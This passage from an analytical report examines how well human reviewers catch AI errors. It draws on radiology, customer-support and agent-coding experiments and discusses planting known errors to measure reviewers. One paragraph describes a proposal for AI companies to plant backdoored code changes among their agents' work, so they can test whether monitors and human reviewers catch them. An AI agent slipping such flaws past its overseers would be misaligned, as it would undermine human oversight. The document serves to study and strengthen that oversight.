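Inkpen and colleagues used the same 40 clips to sort their Stall Catchers volunteers into low, mid and high performers and to set the baseline for measuring their gains. The correlation of −0.59 they found between accuracy without the AI and improvement with it therefore probably overstates the true relationship.

The volunteers had also judged 20 practice clips (Stage 1), which were not used to form the groups. Measuring the gains against their results on those clips gives a rough check.

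| Group | Practice (Stage 1) | Alone (Stage 2) | With the AI (Stage 4) | Gain from Stage 2 | Gain from Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 53% | 51% | 67% | 16 points | 14 points |
| Mid performers | 68% | 68% | 74% | 6 points | 6 points |
| High performers | 83% | 88% | 88% | none | 5 points |

The low performers' gain hardly shrinks, so luck in Stage 2 probably wasn't the main reason for it. The finding that high performers gained nothing looks less secure. Some of them may have been lucky in Stage 2, which would have raised their baseline and hidden a small benefit.

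This is only a check, because Stage 1 was a short practice round with feedback. It was partly meant to break habits from the normal game, where flowing vessels are much more common than stalls. Also, for nine high performers, a five-point difference is only about nine clips out of 180.

### How many AI errors a test needs

Only the AI's wrong answers provide information about *c*. To distinguish a reviewer who corrects 50% of the AI's errors from one who corrects 15%, an organisation needs each to review about 27 errors, by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). That takes about 270 ordinary cases per reviewer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about 1,350 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

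Even 27 errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's correction rate. A reviewer who corrects about half of them could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 40% would take nearly 390 errors per reviewer.

Estimating *w* also requires many right answers. Distinguishing a reviewer who spoils 2% of right answers from one who spoils 5% takes about 590 right answers per reviewer. A short test made up mostly of AI errors can therefore measure *c* fairly well but provides little information about *w*.

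### Planting errors in ordinary work

The more accurate the AI becomes, the longer an organisation has to wait for its natural errors. It can speed things up by planting known ones. Airports do something similar, since hardly any passengers carry bombs. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

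Test sets such as PERFORMS deal with the same shortage in breast screening, where ordinary audits can take several years to classify a reader (*Look how far we have come*). But people may behave differently when they know they are taking a test. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. In the test, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

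The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer in normal work, although the two settings also differed in other ways. Either way, a reviewer's *c* may be much higher in a test full of AI errors than in normal work. Planting errors at a low rate in real work gives a more realistic figure but takes a long time. At the rate Evans and colleagues used, each radiologist would need more than five years to see 27 planted cancers. Pooling several reviewers' results gives an answer sooner, but only for the group, not for each person.

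Planted errors also need safeguards. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient names, kept the planted cases out of official records, and alerted radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case. A planted bug in software or a false finding in a patient's report would need similar safeguards, so that nobody acts on an error the reviewer missed.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies test their own reviewers this way. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the work of its AI agents and report how many got past both its automated monitors and its human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for human reviewers.

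### When planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one. In the airport study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged 34% of them unrealistic, often because a weapon lay where no terrorist would leave it or seemed to pass through another object. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

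The kinds of error in the test also matter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best single system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers might also find it harder to notice what is missing. If so, a test made only of inserted mistakes could make *c* look better than it is for an AI that tends to leave things out.

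Reusing the AI's past mistakes can make planted errors more realistic. However, the record contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, so it will underrepresent the most convincing ones. Checking a random sample of approved work against later outcomes or an independent panel can help find those missing from the record.

### Repeating the test when the model changes

Equally accurate AIs can suit different reviewers, as in Stall Catchers, so an organisation that switches models can't rely on its old figures, even if the new model is just as accurate overall.

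The organisation can measure the new model's accuracy by running it on stored cases, provided those cases aren't in its training data. Reviewers' unassisted scores remain valid while the task and their skills stay the same, although some people who were senior to the old model may be junior to the new one. But *c* and *w* depend on which mistakes the AI makes and how convincing they are, so reviewers have to retake the assisted test with planted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes.

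## How junior and senior reviewers respond when the AI is wrong

Experiments, most of them in radiology, suggest that reviewers who know a subject well are less likely to be misled by some kinds of AI error, but not by others. Most of these experiments sort people by experience or stage of training, so only a few show which reviewers were more accurate than the AI and which were less accurate.

### An AI that was wrong 12 times in 40

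Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category. Doctors use BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, to help decide whether a woman needs another scan or a biopsy. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. Its suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave it some credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

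Eleven of the radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, another eleven for 13 months, and five for almost 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on the last 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
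| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| AI alone | – | – | 70% |

The last column follows from the other two. For the inexperienced group, 79.7% of the 28 mammograms with right suggestions plus 19.8% of the 12 with wrong ones is 24.7 out of 40, or about 62%. This assumes that the published accuracy with right suggestions also holds for those 28.

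The inexperienced radiologists corrected 20% of the AI's errors, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. All three groups changed 18% to 20% of the AI's correct suggestions to wrong answers. The correction rate in the break-even formula therefore more than doubled with experience, while the wrongful override rate hardly changed.

The very experienced group corrected, on average, between five and six of the AI's 12 errors and wrongly changed about five of its 28 right suggestions. They therefore got about half a mammogram more right than the AI out of 40, but with only five people this difference could easily be chance. If these rates held with a better AI, the group would be less accurate than the AI once the AI's accuracy passed about 72%.

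A clinic would be unlikely to keep using an AI that got 30% of its mammograms wrong. A more accurate AI's errors would do less harm in total, but radiologists might be less prepared for each one. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) treats the experiment as a measure of how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, and cautions against applying its figures directly to practice.

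A more serious limitation, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI. We therefore don't know how many of the 12 the inexperienced group would have got right alone, or which radiologists were more accurate than the AI and which were less.

### Why the unassisted comparison matters

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 40 qualified radiographers, whose main job is to take X-rays, and 54 students. Each person looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21, and first judged without the AI whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

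| Group | AI right: alone | AI right: with the AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Wrong feedback from the AI lowered the students' performance by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Correct feedback raised performance by a similar amount in both groups, 13.0 points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers. The students also reported changing their minds more often after the verdict, 33% of the time compared with 19% for the radiographers.

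The AI's verdicts substantially raised the radiographers' accuracy on some examinations and lowered it on others, but only a comparison with their unassisted scores shows this. With the AI's verdict in front of them, they were about equally accurate whether it was right (65.2%) or wrong (64.3%), so these figures alone would suggest that they ignored it. The figures were close because the AI's mistakes happened to fall on examinations that people found easier.

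The mammography results could mislead in the same way. The inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If the 12 mammograms it got wrong were harder to read than the others, the AI caused only part of that gap. If they were easier, its effect was larger than the gap.

Across all the examinations, the qualified radiographers were about as accurate alone as the AI (57.4% against 57.1%). With its help they reached 64.9%, which is complementarity because the combination did better than either alone. The students' accuracy rose from 49.9% alone to 54.3% with the AI, still below the AI's own. These figures are rough, since the differences in accuracy between students and radiographers were not statistically significant and 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a phone.

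### Having an answer of one's own

The simplest explanation for why juniors follow a wrong AI is that they don't know the right answer themselves. A small model shows how much of the mammography results this could explain.

Suppose a radiologist has the right category and sticks to it in a fraction *k* of cases. In the rest, the radiologist adopts the AI's suggestion with probability *f* and otherwise gives some other wrong answer. Then:

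accuracy when the AI is wrong = *k*

accuracy when the AI is right = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*

On this reading, the published accuracies imply that radiologists had a firm answer in 20%, 25% and 46% of cases (*k*), from the least to the most experienced group. When they lacked one, they deferred to the AI about 75%, 75% and 68% of the time (*f*). The rate of deference was therefore similar across the groups, but the very experienced radiologists had a firm answer more often.

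The model assumes the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. It also can't distinguish a radiologist who never saw the right answer from one who saw it and gave it up.

An experiment with trainees gives some evidence that both happen. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents worked through 15 fictional cases that ChatGPT had written and two breast radiologists had checked. Each case included an AI estimate of the patient's cancer risk. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with the radiologists, and others saw one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

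When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3% when it was correct. The advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. The early residents' accuracy fell most, from 92% to 48%, on cancers whose risk the AI had understated.

Early residents struggled partly because they lacked knowledge. Even when the AI's estimate was correct, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group. But some residents also disregarded what they knew. When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate from the AI, they still followed the AI on what to do next 19% of the time.

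Fourth- and fifth-year residents almost completely resisted the AI's errors, which is surprising because radiologists with nearly 11 years of mammography experience did not. The format probably explains much of this difference. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so they didn't have to spot a tumour in an image. A low risk estimate beside a description of an obvious cancer would look wrong to anyone who knew the signs. This experiment also had no unassisted comparison, and the residents answered online without supervision.

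Low confidence may make people give up their own answers. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated their own skill at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9. Among the residents, the early group's median trust in the AI's estimates was 4 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong. The advanced group's median trust fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart. However, confidence and skill rose together in both experiments, so it is hard to know how much each contributes.

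An AI can also change how confident reviewers are without making them look at the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms alone and then with an AI. When the AI changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. They then have an answer of their own if the AI disagrees, though they may not be willing to defend it.

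### False alarms and missed findings

An AI that looks for disease can flag something harmless or miss something dangerous. Experience seems to help much more with false alarms.

In the mammography experiment, some of the AI's wrong suggestions gave a higher BI-RADS category than the correct one. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly these suggestions pulled each group's ratings. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

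*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a commercial AI that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 brain scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised false alarms on ten of the scans.

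Reading alone, the inexperienced radiologists rated the sites of the AI's false alarms as certainly free of an aneurysm 19 times out of 30. With the AI, they did so only seven times, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The moderately experienced group did so 18 times alone and 14 times with the AI, a difference that could be chance. The very experienced group did so 19 times both with and without the AI. These experts showed no sign of being misled, but with only three people in each group, we can't be confident that other experts would do as well.

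Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. The readers in their study worried little about such misses, because many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that also appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, judged them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly flagged.

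The readers were experienced specialists. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases that the AI had wrongly flagged when they used it, up from 21% without it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) suggests why the AI's false alarms might make readers less likely to raise their own. The AI had marked three areas on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

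The readers may also have become less willing to call women back in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy women they cleared. The design doesn't rule this out, because every reader used the AI second. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports eye-tracking results that count somewhat against it: the way readers looked at the images changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers also had little previous experience with AI and used only one company's product, so people who know a tool's weaknesses might do better.

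### Where people look

Taib and colleagues used eye tracking to find out whether readers searched less when the AI marked nothing. On the cancers the AI missed, readers paused their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Over a 30-second reading, that is about one pause fewer. This difference fits a lazier search but seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity.

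Where reviewers look may matter more than how often they pause. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. But a cancer that the AI fails to mark is likely to be in the tissue they now look at less. The shift in attention that helps on most mammograms could therefore make the AI's misses harder to catch.

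A false alarm also gives the reviewer a specific spot to check. An experienced radiologist can look at the marked artery and recognise an ordinary loop in the vessel. When the AI misses an aneurysm, nothing on the screen prompts a closer look, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan. The advanced residents' results fit this explanation, since they readily rejected falsely low risk estimates when the tumour was already identified in a written report.

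Making the AI flag more areas would reduce its misses but create more work. The screening readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. The Nottingham team therefore recommended that developers reduce misses without increasing the number of marks.

### When experienced people reject good advice

People who resist the AI's errors may also resist its right answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 novices from an online panel. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example for effort rather than innate ability. After brief training, they judged 20 tutor responses alone and 80 with GPT-4's verdicts. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right on 80% of them.

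The tutors misjudged 18% of the responses that the AI judged correctly, while the novices misjudged 11%. The tutors corrected more of the AI's mistakes, 30% compared with 20%. (These figures average the four rounds with AI. The published averages also include the round without it.) Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, the tutors' extra corrections didn't make up for the correct verdicts they rejected. Overall, the tutors judged 72% of responses correctly and the novices 75%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

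The tutors were experts by training but no more accurate than the novices. Working alone, the tutors got 70% right and the novices 71%, so both groups were junior to the AI. The tutors' average age was 22, and their experience may have made them more confident in their judgement without improving it. The experiment therefore shows a risk of treating a qualification as proof of seniority, but not how people who are more accurate than the AI would respond to it.

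Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied more established experts. They asked 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. When the AI was right, the experts changed their diagnosis 21 times between the readings with and without it, and five of those changes were from right to wrong. The non-experts made 76 changes, six of them from right to wrong.

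The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on only 11 wrong changes. By the published counts, both groups also misdiagnosed about 19% of the videos that the AI had classified correctly. The experts were more confident than the non-experts, whether or not the AI was right. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, examiners often had no specific reason beyond a sense that it "did not feel right".

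### What seniority protects against

Seniority protects reviewers most when the AI makes a visible claim that they have the skill to test, such as an implausible risk estimate or a report of an aneurysm that isn't there. It protects them much less when the AI overlooks something, and it doesn't reliably stop them from rejecting good advice.

Even visible claims can mislead experts. In the endoscopy videos, where the AI's errors included both false alarms and misses, experts gave up five of the 18 correct diagnoses (28%) they had made on videos the AI got wrong. Non-experts gave up 15 of 52 (29%), although the expert figure comes from very few decisions. Similarly, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports no strong differences by experience in the direction of the AI's effects on second readers.

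An expert may also recognise an error and follow the AI anyway, because of pressures that more training in reading scans won't remove. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to order follow-up scans for findings the AI had flagged, even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there, because of possible legal consequences. One reader pointed out that referring doctors also become uneasy about a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

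Experience with an AI can even become a weakness if the AI changes. In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that experts who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI's results worse. Clauser recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

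## Whether AI assistance narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts

In many studies, AI assistance helps novices more than experts. But most of this research measures only one of at least three relevant differences between the two groups, so it doesn't show that employers can replace experts with novices who use AI, particularly for checking the AI's work.

### Three different gaps

The output gap is the difference between seniors' and juniors' assisted accuracy. It matters most to whoever receives the finished work.

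The skill gap between novices and experts is the difference in their unassisted accuracy. Giving reviewers an AI doesn't immediately change that gap, but months of working with one might, if they learn from it or fall out of practice.

The error-catching gap is the difference in their correction rates. For oversight, this gap matters most.

AI assistance can nearly close the gap in accuracy between novices and experts while leaving a large gap in how many of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases. A junior who would get 70 right alone accepts all of the AI's answers, and so gets 90. A senior who would get 91 right alone corrects five of the AI's ten errors but changes three of its right answers to wrong ones, and so gets 92.

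| | Junior | Senior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 70 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 21 |
| Right when working with the AI | 90 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 2 |
| AI errors corrected | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 |

A manager who saw only the middle row might think the two reviewers were nearly interchangeable. If a bad update left the AI right on only 70 cases, the junior would get 70 right and the senior about 83, assuming the senior corrected and spoiled the AI's answers at the same rates as before.

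The break-even formula shows why the output gap reveals so little about error-catching. Subtracting the junior's assisted accuracy from the senior's gives:

output gap = (1 − *a*)(*c* of senior − *c* of junior) + *a*(*w* of junior − *w* of senior)

The difference in correction rates affects the output gap only in the cases that the AI gets wrong, a fraction 1 − *a* of the total. A 50-point difference adds five points to the gap if the AI is 90% accurate, but half a point if it is 99% accurate. A more accurate AI can therefore make juniors' results look like seniors' without making juniors better at catching errors.

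In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy except when the AI was wrong.

### Customer support

Some of the best evidence that AI can narrow the output gap comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents during the gradual introduction of an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.

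The less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The quality gap therefore narrowed partly because the best agents got worse.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a large randomised experiment at the e-commerce company Alibaba. The AI assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution as text, which the human agent could use, change or ignore. Agents whose customer ratings were in the lowest fifth before the experiment improved their ratings the most. Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in a simple before-and-after comparison, because low-rated agents without the assistant should also drift back toward the average.

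Issues resolved per hour and customer ratings don't measure how often an agent caught a bad suggestion, so both results provide little evidence about the error-catching gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find signs that the assistance helped workers learn, which would also have narrowed the skill gap if the novices learned more than the experts.

### Medical imaging

Reviews of medical imaging also tend to find the largest gains among less experienced readers. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) covers research published from 2021 to March 2026, mostly on X-rays. Trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally improved the most, which narrowed the gap with experts but didn't eliminate it.

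The benefit also depended on which bone was fractured. AI detected hip fractures well, and several reports suggested that it could bring less experienced readers close to specialist performance. But it often found fewer neck and spine fractures than attending radiologists did, so a junior who relied on it for those could miss fractures that a senior would have found.

Glinkowski and colleagues did not combine the studies' figures statistically. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) did so for cancer scans in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, using 13 studies that reported results for individual readers. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

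| Reader's experience | Cancers found alone | Cancers found with AI | Reduction in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 39% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 38% |
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 35% |

The gap between the least and most experienced readers fell from 15 percentage points to 8. But all three groups reduced their missed cancers by a similar proportion. The least experienced gained more points largely because they had missed more cancers to begin with.

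This is a ceiling effect, because someone who already finds 77% of cancers can't gain more than 23 points. The narrowing is still real for patients, who benefit from every extra cancer found, but a larger gain in points is weak evidence that juniors make better use of the AI. A ceiling can't explain the small decline in quality among the best support agents, because it limits gains but doesn't cause losses.

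These averages are also uncertain, with a plausible range of 44% to 77% for the least experienced readers working alone. Seven studies covered that group and ten covered the most experienced, so the groups were partly reading different scans for different cancers. Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. In one study of 18 readers, those with under five years' experience rose to about the level of those with ten or more.

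### Who counts as junior?

Studies that compare junior and senior readers are harder to pool when they define "junior" differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of AI that marks possible lung nodules, small spots that may be an early sign of cancer. With the AI, the share of nodules found rose by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 points for senior readers.

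Singh and colleagues warn against reading these figures as evidence that juniors benefit more. The junior figure combines three studies and has a plausible range of about three to 32 points. The senior figure comes from one study with readers of five, ten and 25 years' experience. One of the junior studies classed a reader with five years' experience as less experienced, so the same radiologist could count as junior in one study and senior in another. Another junior study averaged across readers with two, six and eight years' experience.

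The figures also count only nodules found. Four of the five studies that reported false alarms found more of them with AI, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. A junior who accepted every mark could score much better on nodules found while sending more healthy people for follow-up scans.

### The chest X-ray competition

Junior radiologists appear to have missed out on the benefits of AI assistance in one competition in China. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked 111 radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays for 14 signs, such as a broken rib or an enlarged heart. The radiologists then checked another 50 with an AI that drew boxes around suspected problems. Each correct judgement earned one point, for a maximum of 700 in each half.

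| Group | Number | Typical score alone | Typical score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (under 6 years) | 50 | 593 | 613 | 20 |
| Intermediate (6 to 14 years) | 32 | 597 | 622 | 25 |
| Senior (15 years or more) | 29 | 599 | 616 | 17 |

Guo and colleagues reported statistically significant improvements for the intermediate and senior doctors but not for the juniors. They suggested that juniors might find it harder to dismiss the AI's mistakes.

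However, the juniors gained more points than the seniors, and the gap between the two groups fell from six points to three. The seniors' result was significant and the juniors' was not, but this doesn't show that the groups responded differently. It is also hard to see why a test on 50 people found no significant difference for the juniors, since the middle half of them scored between about 584 and 595 alone, and between 608 and 620 with the AI.

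Years of experience also made little difference to scores on this test, only six points out of 700, so there was hardly any gap to narrow. Everyone used the AI in the second half, on different X-rays, so practice or easier films might account for some of the gains. The competition is therefore poor evidence that AI either narrows or widens the gap.

### An AI that was always right

Perhaps assistance narrows the output gap when people can use the AI's answer unchanged, and widens it when they have to define the task, choose among suggestions or find mistakes. Customer support fits this explanation, because a novice can send a good reply without being able to write one. The fracture results also fit, since juniors came closest to specialists on bones where the AI performed well.

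If accuracy were all that mattered, an AI that never made mistakes should bring novices almost level with experts. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) reports a simulation that comes close to testing this, because it used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. In it, 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments checked 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. They judged each X-ray first without the AI, then saw its marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

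A pneumothorax counted as caught if the doctor either identified it at first or ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI. On the five that were hard to see, general practitioners caught 50% alone and 80% with the AI. Emergency medicine specialists caught 63% alone and 92% with the AI. Both groups gained about 30 percentage points, so the gap hardly changed.

The general practitioners had more to gain, but they acted on the AI's correct alerts less often. Of the hard cases they had not identified alone, they caught 59% with the AI's help, compared with 79% for the specialists. If they had acted on those alerts as often as the specialists did, they would have caught 89% in total, and the gap would have shrunk from about 13 points to three.

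Even a correct answer helps only if the reader can tell that it deserves attention. In the formula for the output gap, the correction rate has no effect if the AI is always right, and any remaining gap comes from correct answers that people failed to use.

The figures are rough because the survey's answer options confused people, and 30% of responses were inconsistent. For example, some doctors identified a pneumothorax and then said the AI had persuaded them not to order a scan. The doctors were also answering a survey, where a missed case harmed no one.

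### Choosing among suggestions

Many tools offer several possible answers and leave the user to choose. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, by Allen and Choudhury, studies one used by IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. The staff fix problems such as a locked account by finding the right instructions among more than 7,000 sets. The tool suggested the closest matches. The worker selected one and had to check details such as the server address before the tool carried it out.

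The company tested the tool on 154 volunteers. Most received four problems to solve by hand and slightly changed versions of the same four to solve with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the volunteers this.

Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The most experienced did about equally well both ways, and the least experienced did worse with the tool. The tool therefore seems to have widened the middle group's lead over the least experienced and narrowed its gap with the most experienced. Because the company gave harder problems to higher-level staff, the experiment is better evidence of who benefited than of the size of the gap between groups.

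Beginners and veterans both turned down many correct suggestions, but apparently for different reasons. They usually did this by "releasing" a problem, leaving it for someone to solve by hand later. The problems beginners released typically took colleagues at their level nine minutes longer than the ones they attempted, and beginners told the researchers they hadn't known what to do. Veterans released problems no harder than the ones they attempted. They worried that a command chosen from a short label might bring down other systems, and felt they would be responsible. One veteran with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

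When workers did attempt a problem with the tool, their success rose steadily with experience. Veterans were best able to use the suggestions well but often didn't. If the explanation based on types of task were right, they should have gained the most.

Reputation could give less skilled workers another reason to reject good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a workplace in which only highly skilled workers have good reason to override an algorithm. Less skilled workers sometimes override it too, because following it might reveal their lack of skill. This result is theoretical, and the beginners in the IT experiment gave a simpler reason.

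The scoring may also understate how well the beginners did. It counted a released problem as a failure, but in normal work someone would still solve it by hand. A beginner who can't tell whether a command is safe may be right to leave it alone, even if trusting a tool that was usually right would have solved more problems.

### Steering an AI agent

AI agents can now carry out a whole project, leaving the user to define the problem and judge the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists work this way at a large technology company. Eight were experts and twelve were novices, based on how they rated their own data-science skills.

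Each participant had 30 minutes with an AI coding agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to invent a reasonable substitute. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it made the circular error of building the substitute from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. This is like defining "likely to leave" as working long hours, then finding that long hours predict who will leave. The model looks more than 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't show whether it can predict who actually leaves.

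The experts more often explored the data, broke the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use. The novices more often pasted in the instructions, left the decisions to the agent and checked its work superficially. One designer sent just two prompts, using the second to ask the agent whether its work met the requirements. The result got full marks for completeness, but the designer couldn't explain how the model worked.

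| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a fully working analysis with example results | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average score for valid methods | 50% | 59% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 22% | 51% |
| Finished models with the circular error | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

An employer who judged only how finished the work looked would have ranked the novices above the experts, even though the experts understood more. Across all participants, those who stayed more involved tended to understand more and finish less.

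Expertise helped less with catching the circular error than we might expect. None of the 11 people whose models contained the error noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, spotted or deliberately avoided this kind of error. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. Experts with low scores had generally left most of the work to the agent. One gave the job to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

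People's descriptions of how closely they supervise AI may not help an employer much either. Before the task, participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with an AI. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference between ratings and behavior, since the ratings described participants' normal work.

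This experiment fits the idea that experts have an advantage when users must frame the task themselves. But it can't show that the AI widened the gap, because nobody did the main task without the AI. The experiment was also small, and Ma and colleagues present its results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

The time limit probably affected the results too. The company had given job applicants several days to complete this task, but participants in the study had only 30 minutes, so careful exploration left them less time to finish. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI may reduce differences in skill when time is short but help experts more when it is not.

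### How far the task explains the results

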